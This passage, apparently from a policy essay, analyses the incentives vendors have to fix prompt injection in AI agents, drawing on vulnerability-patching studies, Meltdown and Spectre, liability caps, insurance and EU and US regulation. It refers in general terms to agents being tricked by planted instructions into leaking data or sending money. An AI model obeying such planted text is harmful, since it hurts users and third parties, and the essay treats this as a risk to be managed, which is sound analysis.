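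Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, used records from the US National Vulnerability Database, US-CERT and vendors' websites. They found that vendors patched faster under pressure from legislation, and that they patched flaws threatening the secrecy or accuracy of data sooner than flaws that could only make a system unavailable.

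Publicity about a flaw can also lower the vendor's share price. Telang and Wattal (2007) studied 147 vulnerability announcements about 18 software companies and found that a company's shares fell about 0.6% on average, after adjusting for market movements. The fall was larger when the flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.6% is $600 million, far more than most patches cost. But the study measured prices around the day of the news, so the loss may not have lasted, and a company whose shares recover a month later has less reason to redesign anything. Many of the announcements also came from newspapers, which tend to cover the worst flaws, so the average may overstate the effect of a typical flaw.

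These studies are about flaws that vendors knew how to patch. Nobody has a structural fix for open-ended agents, so publicity can't speed up the release of one.

### What Meltdown and Spectre cost Intel

Investors reacted strongly to Meltdown and Spectre at first. Intel's shares fell 3.4% on January 3, 2018, more than five times the average fall in Telang and Wattal's sample, and another 1.8% the next day. By January 26, after strong quarterly results, the shares were trading above their price before the disclosure.

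Intel's sales did not visibly suffer either. The company reported revenue of $70.8 billion for 2018, then a record and 13% more than the year before. Revenue from its data center business, whose customers were among those with the most to lose from the flaws and the slowdowns, rose 21%. Spectre affected Intel's competitors too, so customers could not escape it by switching. Some may have bought extra processors to make up for lost speed, though Intel's totals don't separate out those purchases.

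The lawsuits also cost Intel less than they might have. By mid-February 2018, it faced 30 class actions from customers and two from shareholders. A federal court in Oregon dismissed the combined US customer case in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2023.

Intel still had to pay for engineering and legal work. The flaws also damaged trust in the company and may have slowed its sales growth. Intel later lost business to AMD, but manufacturing delays are a more likely explanation than Spectre. Customers, whose machines ran slower, seem to have been hurt more than Intel. Intel nevertheless fixed Meltdown in new chips, because doing so barely slowed them.

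### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who bore most of the losses | Who could make the structural fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tones | AT&T | AT&T | First link after about 15 years |
| SQL injection | Website owners, software customers and people whose data leaked | The developers of each program | Fix known in 1998, attacks still succeeding in 2023 |
| Memory errors in Android | Phone owners | Google | From 76% of vulnerabilities to under 20% in six years |
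| Meltdown | Cloud providers and computer users | Chip makers | Fixed in new chips |
| Spectre | Cloud providers and computer users | Nobody, at an acceptable speed | Mitigations only |

Bearing the losses from a flaw isn't enough to produce a quick repair. AT&T was slow to repair its network even though it owned the network and lost the revenue. But its losses were small compared with its investment in the equipment that a repair would replace, and waiting was probably the right decision for society as well as for the company. A slow repair isn't always a sign of bad incentives, because some repairs cost more than the damage they prevent.

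Google's case shows that a company can also move quickly when most of the losses fall on others. Rust saved Android's developers work, so it was worth adopting even apart from security. Google did bear some of the losses, since it had to write the patches and protect Android's reputation.

The simple model therefore needs one more term. A vendor has a reason to make a structural fix when *sL* + *B* > *C*, where *L* is the total loss the fix would prevent, *s* is the vendor's share of that loss, *B* is whatever else the vendor gains, and *C* is what the fix costs the vendor, including lost sales. AT&T bore most of the loss itself, so *s* was close to 1, but *L* was small compared with *C*. The new signaling became worthwhile when computer-controlled switches raised *B*. For Google, *B* was large and *C* was low because the policy applied only to new code. With Spectre, *C* is so high that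 changing *s* would make little difference.

The SQL injection case most resembles that of the vendor with a 10% share. Most of the people whose data attackers took through such a flaw in MOVEit had no dealings with its maker, Progress Software. Progress's revenue rose 15% that financial year, partly because it had bought another company. In August 2024, Progress announced that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had ended its investigation without recommending enforcement action.

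Incentives don't explain all of the SQL injection record, however. Many website owners wrote unsafe queries, even though they would bear the losses themselves, because they didn't know the queries were unsafe. Making them bear more of the losses would have helped only if it had also led them to discover the problem.

### Who pays when an agent is tricked

An agent's vendor can limit its share of the losses by contract. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's consumer terms of use capped its liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. If an agent on a $20-a-month plan were tricked into losing $5,000 of the user's money, the user could recover at most $240 under such a cap, just under 5% of the loss. Courts don't always enforce these limits, and a vendor can also lose customers after a well-publicized theft, so its share may be higher. Losses can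 also fall on people who have no contract with the vendor, such as someone whose confidential email is in the user's inbox.

Approval prompts shift responsibility to the user less obviously. An agent that asks before sending an email gives the user a real chance to stop an attack, but if the user approves, there is also a record that they agreed to the action. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Users therefore get little practice at refusing, though the high rate doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are presumably legitimate.

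In the cash machine cases, a customer who disputed a withdrawal had to show that the bank's system was at fault, while the bank held all the records. A user who disputes a payment made by an agent could face a similar problem, because they would need to show that a planted instruction caused it, and the evidence may exist only in the vendor's logs. If the user also clicked "approve", the vendor can easily argue that the user authorized the payment. Vendors would have more reason to keep good records and design clearer approval prompts if they had to prove that the user really wanted the payment.

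Competition adds to the problem because an agent that works for an hour without interruption is more useful than one that keeps asking questions. Anderson noticed a similar pressure in operating systems, whose makers left security controls weak or easy to bypass because strict ones made work harder for application developers. Companies that build tools for making agents also face this pressure, since restrictive defaults can drive developers to a competitor.

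The same pressure can favor better designs. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach, reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. The agent needed to ask less often because it could do less damage. As with Rust, a security measure gave users something they wanted anyway. A sandbox doesn't remove prompt injection, and it suits programming better than email, where the harmful action may use the same tool as the legitimate one.

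### Treating luck as safety

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who wrote *Trust No AI*, argues that vendors have come to treat unsafe behavior as normal. The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but those shuttles returned safely, and the damage gradually became acceptable. Rehberger sees the same process in companies that let a model's output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they reduce human oversight and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

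Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes a loss that makes headlines. Companies estimate the formula's *L* from the losses they have seen. If those losses are small, even a company that would bear all of them has little reason to give up a popular feature.

Few known losses after several years are weak evidence for the companies' view that the risk is small, because a short record can easily miss rare disasters. An agent with a 1% chance each month of a catastrophic breach would still have a 79% chance of going two years without one. During those two years, the vendor would probably also give it access to more accounts, so the eventual breach would do more damage than the early record suggested.

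Rehberger's argument fits some decisions better than others. Vendors have kept training their models against injection, and OpenAI has said publicly that the problem may never go away. A company that had stopped noticing the danger would not usually publish such a warning. But a company that does publish one may still be normalizing the danger if the warning does not affect which features it releases.

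### Customers and insurers who can push back

Large business customers can negotiate terms that a consumer can't, and they can refuse to buy. In April 2025, JPMorgan Chase's head of information security published an open letter asking software suppliers to give security at least as much priority as new features. That December, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Such advice gives vendors a direct reason to improve, because a bank that blocks a browser also stops paying for it. But the bank will mainly negotiate protection for itself. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own home computer, but would hardly pay $1 to keep it from being hijacked to attack somebody else's.

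Published attack success rates help customers tell good security from bad, which makes it easier for a careful vendor to charge for its work. They are most useful if the vendor doesn't choose the test. Anderson describes a government scheme for certifying secure products in which vendors chose and paid their evaluators, which gave them a reason to look for the most lenient one. A vendor that designs its own injection benchmark has a similar incentive to make it easy.

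Insurers could use attack rates to set premiums, charging less for agents with narrow permissions. So far, some have avoided the risk instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Other insurers have begun to sell specialized cover for AI failures.

Prompt injection is hard to insure because many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same agent and a single attack works on all of them, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. The later paper by Anderson and Moore identifies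 such correlation as a main obstacle to insuring computer security. An insurer may respond by limiting its cover instead of pressing for a better design.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates software and connected devices sold in the EU. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's reporting rules as a change from a system that relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. ComplexDiscovery reports that these rules have applied since September 11, 2026, and that the act generally applies from December 11, 2027.

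A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single reporting platform (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the rules also cover organizations that support open-source software, to the extent that they help develop the product. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how they can reduce the harm.

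A vendor can complete its final report on a vulnerability under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act without fixing the underlying flaw. The European Commission's short summary of the reporting duties, *Cyber Resilience Act*, puts the deadline 14 days after a "corrective measure" is available, but the law itself refers to a "corrective or mitigating measure". Blocking one route for leaking data can therefore be enough. If the vendor has neither a fix nor a mitigation, the 14-day period doesn't begin, and the authorities must share the details only with those who need them. The response team can still ask for interim reports.

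Active exploitation means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. EchoLeak would not have met this test, because only researchers are known to have used it. Neither would Meltdown in 2017, so the rule would not have required Intel to warn governments during the embargo. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an academic analysis of the act, compares the European concept with the American one of known exploited vulnerabilities. One difference is that CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only when there is clear guidance on what to do about it, whereas a manufacturer in the EU must report an actively exploited flaw even if it has no remedy.

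From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to meet the act's design requirements, one of which is that products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This probably doesn't rule out all agents that act on untrusted text, though a literal reading could, since prompt injection is well known in the industry. The requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of a risk assessment, and the first requirement on the list is only for an appropriate level of security.

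Other requirements fit a structural flaw better. A product must have secure default settings, process only the data it needs, limit the ways an attacker can reach it and reduce the impact of an incident. It must also protect commands against manipulation the user has not authorized, which comes close to describing prompt injection. An agent that starts with access to one folder and asks for more would be easier to justify under these rules than one that starts with access to the whole mailbox. A manufacturer that finds its product doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. How strictly regulators apply these rules to agents will depend on technical standards and early enforcement.

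The act may also leave out agents that customers reach only through a website. It covers remote computing that a product needs in order to work, so an agent inside a browser or a phone app is likely to fall under it.

### Compensation for victims

Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act go to governments, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

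Several of its rules would raise a vendor's share of the losses. A contract can't exclude this liability, so a $240 cap would not bind a consumer with a valid claim. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes for a defective product. When a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, which partly makes up for the victim not having the vendor's logs.

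The directive doesn't excuse a manufacturer just because a flaw has no fix. A manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but prompt injection has been public for four years. The victim still has to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A vendor may argue that no one can expect perfect resistance from a language model, but according to the directive's preamble, supplying information with a defective product can't by itself make it safe.

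But under the directive only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. A family might have a claim if an injection made an agent delete their photographs. A company whose customer records leaked would not. A person whose savings an agent sent to a thief would probably have to rely on other laws, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. Leaks and thefts like these are among the most likely results of a successful injection, so most of the vendor's share of the cost will still depend on contracts, data protection law and national courts.

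### Promises instead of liability in the United States

US policy relies more on persuasion. In May 2024, 68 companies signed CISA's voluntary Secure by Design pledge. One of its goals was to show progress within a year towards a significant reduction in at least one class of vulnerability. A company could meet this goal by working on SQL injection and did not have to choose a class with no known fix.

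In January 2026, the White House budget office also stopped requiring federal agencies to get a standard statement from software makers that they followed secure development practices. Each agency can now decide what to ask for. As a large customer, the government could still demand AI agents with narrow permissions, but those demands may now differ between agencies.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about security, and it has done so over SQL injection. The clothing company Guess settled such a case in 2003, as did the pet supplies chain Petco in 2004. Both had promised to protect customers' information while their websites were open to a well-known attack that simple measures would have stopped. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix in open-ended agents, so a similar case would more likely depend on what the vendor promised. A company that openly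 described the risk would have a stronger defense than one that called its agent immune, even if both sold the same product.
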